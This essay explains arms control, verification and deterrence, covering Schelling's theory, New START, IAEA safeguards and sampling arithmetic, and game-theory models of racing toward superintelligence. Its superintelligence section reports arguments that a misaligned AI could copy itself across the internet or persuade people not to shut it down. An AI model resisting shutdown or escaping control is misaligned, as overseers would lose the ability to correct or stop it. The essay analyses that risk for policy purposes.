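# Verification and deterrence in arms control for technologies whose first use is catastrophic

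## How arms control, verification and deterrence work

In arms control, rival states accept limits on their weapons while remaining rivals. Governments have relied on verification and deterrence to make these limits hold. Under a verified treaty, each party checks what the other does and responds to breaches. Under deterrence, each keeps forces that make a forbidden act look futile or ruinous, with or without a treaty. Both methods took their present form around nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and some writers on AI policy now propose applying them to the most powerful AI systems. Both are harder to rely on when a technology's first use could be catastrophic, because states can catch a cheat or retaliate against an attacker only after somebody has acted.

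### What arms control is for

The usual definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control*, a 1961 book by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. It covers "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that serve three purposes: to make war less likely, to make any war smaller and less violent, and to lower the political and economic cost of preparing for it. Egel and Vaynman's *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021) criticizes analysts for readily quoting this definition but failing to apply it. The definition covers more than signed treaties with numerical limits. For example, after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a "hotline" for talking during a nuclear emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) treats the hotline as part of the same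 history as the missile treaties, although it removed no weapons.

Schelling (2005) argued in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, that enemies have reason to cooperate on military matters because both sides can lose a nuclear war. Both therefore gain from anything that makes striking first less attractive, prevents false alarms, or avoids spending that the other side's spending would only cancel out. They can do this without trusting each other. Schelling thought that open distrust might even help, and pointed to ancient despots who hated one another and exchanged hostages.

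The three purposes can conflict. A missile that can destroy a city but cannot hit the enemy's missiles gives neither side a reason to strike first, so Schelling considered such weapons stabilising. But they also make any war that occurs far bloodier. Forces that can survive an attack may cost more than the vulnerable ones they replace, which is why he warned that his kind of arms control could cost money instead of saving it.

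Schelling's best example of an agreement was the 1958 pause in nuclear testing. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing without a signed document or a right to inspect, each expecting that if it resumed, the other would too. He called that expectation the main sanction behind any arms control agreement. The pause ended much as his account would predict. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, the United States responded in kind two weeks later, and in 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a better agreement, a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. But this sequence works only if the other side can make up the cheat's head start.

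Mauer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds three rival aims for arms control in the historical record, each based on a different theory of why wars start. People who blame the arms industry and militarism want disarmament. Those who blame dangerous weapons, as Schelling and Halperin do, want stability. Those who blame aggressive states want treaties that leave peaceful states stronger. Mauer argues that successful treaties have usually served more than one of these aims.

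In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) argues that the founders of stability theory drew their fear of accidental war and surprise attack from a poor reading of July 1914 and Pearl Harbor, and that most historians now see the First World War as the result of deliberate political choices. If he is right, controlling weapons reduces danger less than the theory promises. The weapons could still be dangerous, but a treaty limiting them could not replace a settlement of the underlying political dispute.

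### Limiting arms and stopping their spread

Some agreements limit weapons that both rivals already own. Others try to keep weapons away from states that have none, which is usually called non-proliferation. (Disarmament, in the strict sense, means eliminating a whole class of weapon.) The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) describes non-proliferation as a web of treaties, export controls and international bodies. One of these bodies, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspects civilian nuclear sites to make sure they stay civilian.

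The difference matters most when a state cheats. Between two armed rivals, as Egel and Vaynman explain, restraint is a direct exchange: each side holds back because the other does, and either can stop if the other does. In a treaty with many members, states commit themselves to a general standard of behaviour instead of trading restraint one for one. If a small state secretly builds a bomb in breach of such a treaty, its neighbours can answer in kind only by building bombs too, which would defeat the treaty's purpose. They have to respond in other ways, such as through sanctions, the UN Security Council or force.

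### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* separates three tasks that people often group together as "verification". Monitoring is gathering data about an obligation. Verification is a judgment, made at the political level, on whether a party is meeting that obligation. Enforcement covers the rewards for complying and the penalties for failing to. Inspectors in the field only monitor, so they may record an "ambiguity" but do not declare a "violation".

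New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, shows that monitoring, judging compliance and enforcement are separate jobs. Each side could deploy 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. To monitor this, each watched the other by satellite, received declarations of where every deployed missile was and how many warheads it carried, and made up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Both countries paused the inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to restart them. In January 2023 the US State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russia's compliance with the treaty. It judged that Russia had probably stayed under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, but this judgment was weaker because it relied on intelligence instead of inspections. When Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped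 sending data, the United States withheld its own half-yearly data in return, a mild form of enforcement.

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes the test that American governments have used to judge whether verification is good enough. A treaty is "effectively verifiable" if the United States is confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. This test does not require certainty or the detection of every small violation. When each side has more than a thousand warheads, a dozen hidden ones change little. The test is far harder to meet if a single hidden weapon is militarily significant, or if no response could offset it.

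Detecting a violation does not by itself resolve it. According to the Congressional Research Service, a state that finds a breach can raise it with the other party, change its own forces to offset the violator's gain, or leave the treaty. Fred Iklé, who later ran the US arms control agency, warned in 1961 that a violator may plan to escape punishment as well as detection. Roberts quotes this warning against those who treat monitoring as the whole problem. Monitoring can also put the inspected state at risk, because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

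### Deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an act by changing what the other side expects to get from it. The article *Deterrence theory* gives the common simplification. An attacker holds back when

*P*(costs) × costs > *P*(benefits) × benefits,

where *P* is the probability that the attacker assigns to each. Deterrence by punishment works on the left-hand side, by threatening harm in return. Deterrence by denial works on the right, by making the act unlikely to succeed. A shelter system or a well-guarded border deters by denial. Nuclear deterrence between great powers has rested mainly on punishment, since neither side has been able to stop a large missile attack.

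A threat of punishment is worth only as much as the forces left to carry it out. A state has a second-strike capability if its forces can survive an attack and still retaliate. The arithmetic is simple. If a state owns *N* warheads, a fraction *s* of them survives the enemy's first strike, and the enemy's defences then stop a fraction *d* of the survivors, the state can land

*R* = *N* × *s* × (1 − *d*)

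warheads in reply. A state with 1,000 warheads in silos that the enemy can destroy almost at will (*s* = 0.02) and no defences to face lands 20. A state with 200 warheads, most of them on submarines that the enemy cannot find (*s* = 0.5), lands 100. Counting warheads alone would therefore give the wrong idea of who is safe from attack.

When *s* is low on both sides, even peaceful governments have a reason to strike first. The political scientist Robert Jervis argues in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that if striking first brings a large advantage and war looks likely, a state that wants peace may rationally attack because it expects to be attacked if it waits. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". To remove that fear, each side should want its enemy's retaliatory forces to survive and should leave its own cities open to them, an odd implication that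 early writers on the subject seldom stated outright. By the same reasoning, missile defence is dangerous because it raises *d*, which weakens the other side's reply and its confidence that nobody will strike. Gavin credits this idea of mutual vulnerability with arguably providing the intellectual design of the 1972 treaty that limited such defences.

Strategists have never agreed on how much it takes to reach this state. Albert Wohlstetter, an American analyst, argued in a 1959 essay carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine that the balance was "in fact precarious" and that nobody could take deterrence in the 1960s for granted. Others thought a few surviving weapons would be enough to deter any sane government. Gavin points out that if they were right, it is hard to see why the superpowers needed elaborate treaties to keep the balance stable.

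Arms control and deterrence also require different behaviour. Arms control aims to reassure the other side that it won't be attacked if it behaves, while deterrence aims to convince it that it will be attacked if it doesn't. Jervis sees no conflict in principle, since both messages are conditional, but finds that the policies often contradict each other in practice. Schelling worked on both. In the year his arms control book was published, he also sent President Kennedy a memo on the Berlin crisis, treating nuclear weapons as a way to raise the Soviet Union's sense of risk.

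### Bomb material and AI training

A nuclear explosion needs a material whose atoms split when neutrons hit them and release enough new neutrons to keep the reaction growing. Bomb makers use uranium-235 or plutonium. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and the rest is nearly all uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Engineers enrich uranium, raising its share of uranium-235, by turning it into a gas and spinning it through cascades of centrifuges that separate the slightly lighter atoms. Fuel for power stations is typically 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer about 90. Plutonium forms in reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and chemists then dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. Building the rest of the bomb is serious engineering, but the basic designs date from 1945, while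 making the material takes special plants, a lot of money and months or years of work. The Congressional Research Service therefore calls enrichment and reprocessing the key technologies for states that want nuclear weapons. For the same reason, IAEA inspectors track the quantity of material, and the agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as the amount from which it cannot rule out a first bomb.

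A frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, is a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values, called weights. To train it, developers have the model predict what comes next in huge amounts of text and other data, measure the error, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. They repeat this until the predictions are good, and then usually train the model further on particular tasks. The arithmetic runs on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, wired together in a data centre that can draw as much electricity as a city. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. If 100,000 chips each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for 100 days without a pause, the run comes to about 8.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Real runs achieve only part of that, because chips spend time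 waiting for data. Training produces a file of weights. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable disk, and anyone with a copy can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. Chips and electricity are therefore the bottleneck only until training ends. Unlike enriched uranium, the weights can then be copied and kept in many places at once.

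### The main treaties

The dates below are signature dates. All the agreements except the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention were between Washington and Moscow alone.

| Treaty | Signed | What the parties agreed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968 | States without nuclear weapons will not acquire them; nuclear-armed parties will pursue disarmament and cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy | In force |
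| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | No party will develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins for warfare | In force, without an inspection system |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | Both sides limit their defences against ballistic missiles | Ended; the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | Both sides destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended; the United States withdrew in 2019, alleging Russian cheating |
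| New START | 2010 | Each side deploys at most 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

No treaty now limits the size of the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. The remaining restraint resembles the testing pause of 1958. Six days after New START expired, Russian officials promised to respect its central limits for as long as the United States did, with no inspections to confirm it. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the two countries also maintain some Cold War measures to reduce nuclear risk. China, whose arsenal is growing, has never accepted such limits. On 19 November 2026, the presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S.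 to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

A government that finds a rival exceeding the New START limits can load more warheads onto its own missiles, and a government that loses most of its silos can still retaliate with submarine-launched missiles. Verification and deterrence both depend on the ability to respond. A response might not be possible after the wrong people acquire a first nuclear bomb, an engineered epidemic starts, or an AI system gives its owner a lead nobody can close. Can a verified treaty or mutual deterrence work when a single violation or attack could be decisive?

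## What makes a first use irreversible

Every death is irreversible, so the word needs a narrower meaning in arms control. A first use is irreversible if nobody can repair the harm or if the other side can no longer respond. Either can happen without the other. A state might kill millions of people and still leave its victim able to retaliate, or it might gain a permanent lead over its rivals without killing anyone. Some acts also remove any chance to learn from the error. Diplomats usually improve agreements after something goes wrong, as Washington and Moscow did with their hotline, but this works only if both sides survive the first failure.

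### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, and no authority can reliably settle disputes that touch on national survival. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the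 world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom expects little from halting technology in general or from changing what people want. The remaining options are policing intense enough to stop almost any attempt and global governance strong enough to bind states. Both would be drastic, and he concedes that their desirability also depends on other considerations. Arms control is weaker than either because it leaves rival governments in place and tries to change what each expects to gain.

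He also shows how a catastrophe can remove the chance to learn from a mistake. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium inside it would contribute nothing. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, but the scientists could correct their error. If the 1942 calculation had been wrong, nobody would have survived to correct it.

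Bostrom calls that imaginary disaster "Castle Bravissimo". He supposes that careful work in the 1940s had put the risk of ignition at 1 per cent, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. He thinks it unclear what the leaders of the Manhattan Project would have done. They would have wanted to delay, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. Rivalry with Germany could then have led to the accident.

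### From Hiroshima to superintelligence

A first use can leave its victim unable to respond and still leave a third country free to catch up. The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 was catastrophic and killed tens of thousands of people, but it did not give the United States a lasting advantage over its main rival. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, and Bostrom notes that even without spies it would have needed only another year or two. By 1986 the two countries together held about 70,000 warheads. For Japan, by contrast, *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) treats Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a near-permanent elimination of its ability to compete by force. That slightly overstates the bombs' effect, since Japan was already losing the war and an Allied occupation then disarmed it.

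A disarming nuclear strike would come much closer to settling a rivalry. Bostrom asks what might have happened if submarines had been easy to track, one nuclear explosion had destroyed other warheads over a wider radius, and nobody had been able to detect missile launches in time. Neither superpower could then have kept a second-strike capability, a case he calls "safe first strike". The side that fired first would have survived fairly well, or at least might have believed so, and the reciprocal fear that Schelling described could have pushed both towards war in any crisis. That belief might have been wrong, because war planners of the time largely ignored nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. It could have starved the attacker's own population even if the victim was unable to retaliate.

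Releasing a contagious pathogen, by contrast, need not give anybody an advantage. Bostrom compares two projects that each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the result is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities probably survive. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions after release at a single point, he expects somebody to destroy civilisation within a few years, unless the world has far stronger means of stopping them. Threatening retaliation does little, because the culprits may not care and punishing them doesn't stop the epidemic. Doctors can contain some outbreaks and vaccines can shorten others, but the harm becomes irreparable when the disease spreads faster than people can develop and distribute a defence.

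Superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, is the hardest case to judge because nobody has built it. Governments kept tens of thousands of nuclear warheads for decades without using one in war, but building a superintelligence and using it might not be separate acts. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a system whose goals differed from its developers' could spread copies of itself through the internet or talk people out of shutting it down, so humans could stop it only before it became superintelligent. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar deadline by considering military power. If rivals could still deter the owner of a finished system, the system would not have given its owner a decisive advantage, so any attack meant to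 prevent such an advantage has to come before the system is finished. On both arguments, the irreversible step could be the completion of training, which happens inside a data centre and need not hurt anyone at the time.

There are good reasons to doubt that the step would be so final. Rendall and colleagues report the view of James Fearon, a political scientist, that a nuclear state could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Spies might steal the trained model. Katzke and Futerman concede that if capabilities grew gradually, other states could keep up with their own projects. To gain an advantage that others could not counter, a state would need both a sudden jump in capability and a way to avoid nuclear retaliation. If people lost control of the system, however, a surviving nuclear arsenal would be of little use, because no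 enemy government would be responsible.

### Why agreements between rivals usually hold

States keep many agreements that no court could enforce, and the standard explanation starts from the prisoner's dilemma. As Oye (1985) describes it in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, each player most prefers to cheat while the other complies, followed by mutual compliance, mutual cheating, and complying while the other cheats. In a single round, cheating is the better choice whatever the other player does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if they had complied.

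Repeated dealings can make it worthwhile to comply. Suppose that each year a state gets 5 if it cheats while its rival complies, 3 if both comply, 1 if both cheat, and 0 if it complies while its rival cheats. Suppose also that once a state cheats, both cheat every year afterwards. Compared with complying, the first state to cheat gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. If its government values next year's gains at a fraction *δ* of this year's, complying for ever is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) and cheating is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Complying is at least as good when *δ* is 1/2 or more, meaning that the government cares at least half as much about next year as about this one. Oye calls the expectation of further dealings the "shadow of the future".

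The threat of retaliation works only under certain conditions. *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984) notes that tit-for-tat, in which a state copies the other side's last move, depends on prompt retaliation. It also cites Jervis's view that cooperation is easiest when a state loses little if others cheat but would lose a lot in the long run if cooperation collapsed. The 1958 testing pause roughly met both conditions, because the United States could answer Soviet tests within two weeks and had lost little by waiting.

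If one act of cheating wins the contest permanently, the cheater collects 5 that year and every year after, and is never punished. No value of *δ* then makes complying the better choice.

Caro-Burnett and colleagues model this more fully. Two countries compete for a resource year after year, deciding each time how much to arm and whether to settle or fight. A country's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the two countries' total arms, so a country with any weapons always beats one with none. The winner sometimes gets a chance to eliminate the loser at a fixed cost. Patient countries can live together unarmed if there is no such chance, but if there is and elimination is permanent, greater patience makes unarmed peace harder to sustain.

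Patience can make a country more willing to attack because the cost of eliminating a rival falls once, while the gain continues every year. Suppose a resource is worth 10 a year, two countries split it equally in peacetime, and defeating and eliminating the rival costs 60. The winner gains an extra 5 a year and breaks even after 12 years, so a government that looks fifty years ahead is tempted to attack, while one that looks ten years ahead is not. If the loser can recover, or if elimination costs enough, some cooperation becomes possible again, though it may alternate with war. Caro-Burnett and colleagues assume that diplomacy always finds the best available outcome, so bad negotiating does not explain the result.

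In a related model, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) finds that two states can cooperate by limiting their military competition, but only up to what Fearon calls a "war constraint." Disarming beyond that point is self-defeating because it makes an attack too attractive.

### How much chance of success a treaty can allow

A simple inequality shows how much harder a treaty's task becomes as the prize for cheating grows. Let *r* be the value to a state of complying. Let *W* be its value if it cheats and succeeds, and *p* its value if the other side stops it and punishes it. Finally, let *s* be the chance that it succeeds before anyone stops it (not, as in the earlier formula for retaliation, the share of warheads that survives a strike). A state that weighs only these averages complies if

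*r* ≥ *sW* + (1 − *s*)*p*.

Subtracting *p* from both sides gives *r* − *p* ≥ *s*(*W* − *p*). As long as *W* is larger than *p*, it follows that

*s* ≤ (*r* − *p*)/(*W* − *p*).

If *r* = 100, *p* = 40 and successful cheating is worth 200, the state complies as long as its chance of success, *s*, is no more than 37.5 per cent. Inspectors could miss more than a third of attempts and the treaty would still hold. If success is worth 1,000, the limit falls to 6.25 per cent, and the other parties have to stop at least 15 attempts in 16. Detection lowers *s* only if somebody acts on it in time.

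Making the punishment harsher by cutting *p* from 40 to 0 in the second example raises the limit only to 10 per cent. Adding 40 to the value of complying instead raises it slightly more, to 10.4 per cent. When the prize is very large, rewards for keeping an agreement can therefore matter as much as penalties for breaking it.

The value of complying also depends on what a state expects its rival to do. If it sees a 10 per cent chance that the rival will cheat and win, an outcome it values at −200, complying is worth 70 instead of 100. With *W* at 1,000, the highest tolerable chance that its own cheating would succeed then drops from 6.25 to about 3.1 per cent. Inspections that expose a state's military secrets would also lower *r*. Each government can therefore come close to breaking a treaty because it trusts the other less, even if its own ambitions have not changed.

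### When winning would ruin the winner

So far *W* has been a gain for the violator. If success would also ruin the violator, *W* can fall below *r*, and then the violator has no incentive to cheat even when cheating is certain to succeed.

Katzke and Futerman apply this reasoning to a race for superintelligence between the United States and China. People who favour racing usually assume that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument, but argue that these assumptions make racing disastrous.

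A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project before completion, by hacking, with conventional weapons or even with a limited nuclear strike. The leading state could avoid such an attack only if its rivals didn't grasp what was at stake, if it kept near-perfect secrecy, or if its rivals thought they could win themselves, which would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety. If the project succeeded, its developers might lose control of a system that could by assumption defeat any army. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would probably require very fast progress, which is also when control is hardest. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give a few people overwhelming power at home and make a coup much easier, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

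They conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma and that racing is self-defeating. Oye describes the same game under its older name, the stag hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well. If one runs after a rabbit, he eats a little and the others go hungry. Nobody wants to leave the hunt unless he suspects somebody else will.

How much trust a state needs before holding back depends on how much worse racing is than mutual restraint. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a two-way race 1, and holding back while the other races 0. A state should then hold back if it sees at least an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint is worth only 3, it needs to see a 50 per cent chance. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

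The weakness in the argument is that governments act on the danger they perceive. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If American leaders regard Chinese domination as no better than extinction, they build. That decision depends on how bad they think domination is compared with extinction. If China's project carried the same 10 per cent risk of losing control, American leaders would hold back once they judged loss of control more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese domination.

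Leaders have no agreed way to weigh defeat against catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treats defeat as the worse outcome. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing the first atomic test, saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than risk ending mankind.

Leaders may also disagree about how likely disaster is. Suppose that a controlled success is worth 1,000 and a loss of control −5,000. A government that puts the chance of losing control at 15 per cent values undetected cheating at 100, no more than complying, and has no reason to cheat. One that puts it at 5 per cent values undetected cheating at 700, and will cheat if its chance of getting away with it exceeds about 9 per cent. Both governments could reach their estimates from the same research. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between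 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, while roughly half put the chance lower.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses such estimates in a model in which two states each either race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. The model expresses the harm of catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, its formulas give the following results.

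| Cost of losing control, compared with the value of a safe win | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 times | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 times | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above about 8.9 times | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other |

A state that is well ahead may also pause out of caution while its rival, seeing a chance to overtake, keeps racing. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses can still win and faces no risk of catastrophe if it does, which makes the case for a moratorium look stronger than it is. They also assume that both states estimate the cost to be the same, and leave differing beliefs to future work.

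They argue that the perceived danger is growing, and cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI, and the safety institutes that governments later founded. The evidence is weaker for the most important government, the United States. Rendall and colleagues point out that President Trump, who declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026, has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human goals. They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now, but think it might start if Washington convinces it that a race has begun. The self-defeating-race argument gives governments a good reason to restrain themselves, but the least cautious of them may not see it.

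### Small risks over many years

When a failure is irreversible, even a low yearly risk deserves attention. If the chance of disaster is *q* each year, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 39 per cent over 50 years and 63 per cent over a century. Rendall and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that nuclear deterrence is statistically almost certain to fail in the long run, and they warn that decades without nuclear war have made governments complacent.

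The formula assumes that the yearly risk stays constant, but nobody knows whether it does. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade, the total never exceeds about 18 per cent. The total approaches 100 per cent only if the yearly risk falls too slowly or not at all. States have sometimes reduced the risk, for example by moving missiles onto submarines. They have also learned from crises that ended without war, but they can learn this way only while failures stay small.

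The same arithmetic applies to the number of actors. Rendall and colleagues warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several developers decides the outcome for all. If five developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one went ahead. The risk also grows with the number of attempts to cheat on a treaty. If inspectors and governments stop 95 per cent of attempts, there is still a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. A treaty against an irreversible act therefore has to deter most attempts and stop nearly all of the rest.

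## Detecting a violation in time

To stop a violation, a government has to detect it in time to act. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, applied the American standard of effective verification to the INF Treaty in 1988, while the US Senate was considering whether to approve it. Under that standard, the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the Soviet Union the benefit.

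The test sets a deadline. Let *B* be the time that a violator needs to gain its benefit, *D* the time that the other side takes to detect the breach, and *R* the time that it then needs to confirm the evidence, agree on a response and carry it out. Verification passes only if

*D* + *R* ≤ *B*.

If a violator needs two years to build the weapon and its rivals need one year to respond, inspectors have a year to find the breach. If the violator needs only two months, the rivals will respond too late even if inspectors find the breach on the first day.

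The INF Treaty was the first US treaty to allow American inspectors onto Soviet soil and Soviet inspectors onto American soil (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2007). Even so, in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the deputy director admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile somewhere. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of ruling that out, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in America. But the Soviet army could not test hidden missiles, train crews to fire them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing, and without testing, training and maintenance the missiles would have no military significance.

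Critics disagreed about which violations were militarily significant. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, Soviet violations of earlier treaties often had been, above all the new SS-25 long-range missile and missile-tracking radars. Others thought that the best-known radar, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, plainly broke the ABM Treaty but would have been little help in shooting down American missiles.

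The IAEA has a harder task because it has to look for much smaller violations. It monitors states that have no nuclear weapons, for which a single bomb would be significant.

### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, including any it fails to declare. The current edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, from 2022, explains the procedure.

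The state first declares its nuclear material in an initial report and describes the design of each nuclear plant. It then reports changes in its stocks within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur, so the agency may not learn of a change for up to about two months. To shorten this delay, some plants also send details of their operations to a secure electronic mailbox, sometimes daily.

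Operators then keep accounts, much as a bank does. They divide each plant into areas, measure what enters and leaves each one, and periodically count everything inside. If *PB* is the stock at the first count, *X* what came in, *Y* what went out and *PE* the stock at the second count, the "material unaccounted for" is

MUF = (*PB* + *X* − *Y*) − *PE*.

In a reactor, which uses whole fuel assemblies, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be zero. In a plant that handles powders or liquids, it almost never is, because some material sticks in the pipes and every measurement has an error. For a plutonium reprocessing plant, the IAEA Safeguards Glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1 per cent of the material in the balance.

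That small percentage matters in a big plant. Suppose a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between two counts, giving a standard error of 8 kg, and somebody removes 8 kg, enough for a first bomb. If the agency tolerates a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, inspectors using the accounts alone would detect the theft only about 9 per cent of the time. The theft would be obvious in a plant handling 80 kg, but the chance of detecting it would be about 1.3 per cent in one handling 8 tonnes. Operators can improve the odds by counting more often, so that each balance covers less material, but inspectors at large plants also need other checks.

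While inspectors are away, seals and cameras preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is. One type of seal loops a fibre-optic cable round a container and logs each time somebody opens the loop. A broken seal does not prove that material is missing, so inspectors measure the contents again to check.

During inspections, the agency's staff compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count items and measure a random selection of them. They normally give 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week elsewhere, but may make some routine visits without warning. They can also visit several plants at once, so that a state cannot have the same material counted at two of them.

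Finally, the agency reaches a conclusion about each state every year, based on its own findings, satellite images, trade data and information from other governments. For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, it can normally conclude at most that the declared material stayed in peaceful use.

### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA plans its checks around how much nuclear material a state would need for a bomb and how quickly the state could turn that material into one. The first measure, the "significant quantity", allows for losses in manufacture, so it is larger than the minimum amount that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The second, "conversion time", is the time needed to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming that the state has already built the plants it needs, tested the process and finished all the non-nuclear parts.

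| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

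The goals in the last column come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary. The current edition no longer lists them, and the agency now plans its work state by state, based on each country's nuclear industry and record of cooperation. But the older goals show the reasoning clearly. Detection time was supposed to roughly match conversion time, and inspectors had to assume that hidden conversion plants were ready to use unless the agency had already ruled out secret nuclear activities in the state.

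The match is poor for the most dangerous material. A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days, almost three weeks before the monthly detection deadline. The goal also covers only *D* in the inequality above and leaves no time for governments to respond, so its value depends on the agency's assumptions being too pessimistic and the state needing longer than the table allows.

### Why one missing item changes the sampling

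Inspectors have neither the time nor the staff to measure everything. If they check *n* of *N* items at random, each missing item escapes notice with a chance of about 1 − *n*/*N*. If *d* items are missing, all of them escape with a chance of about (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*d*</sup>. Setting this equal to *b*, the accepted chance of missing the theft, and solving for *n* gives the IAEA's sampling formula:

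*n* = *N*(1 − *b*<sup>1/*d*</sup>).

Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with 1 kg of plutonium, and a thief needs eight of them for a significant quantity. If the agency accepts a 10 per cent chance of missing the theft, inspectors have to check about 50 cans. To detect the theft of a single can with the same probability, they would have to check 180.

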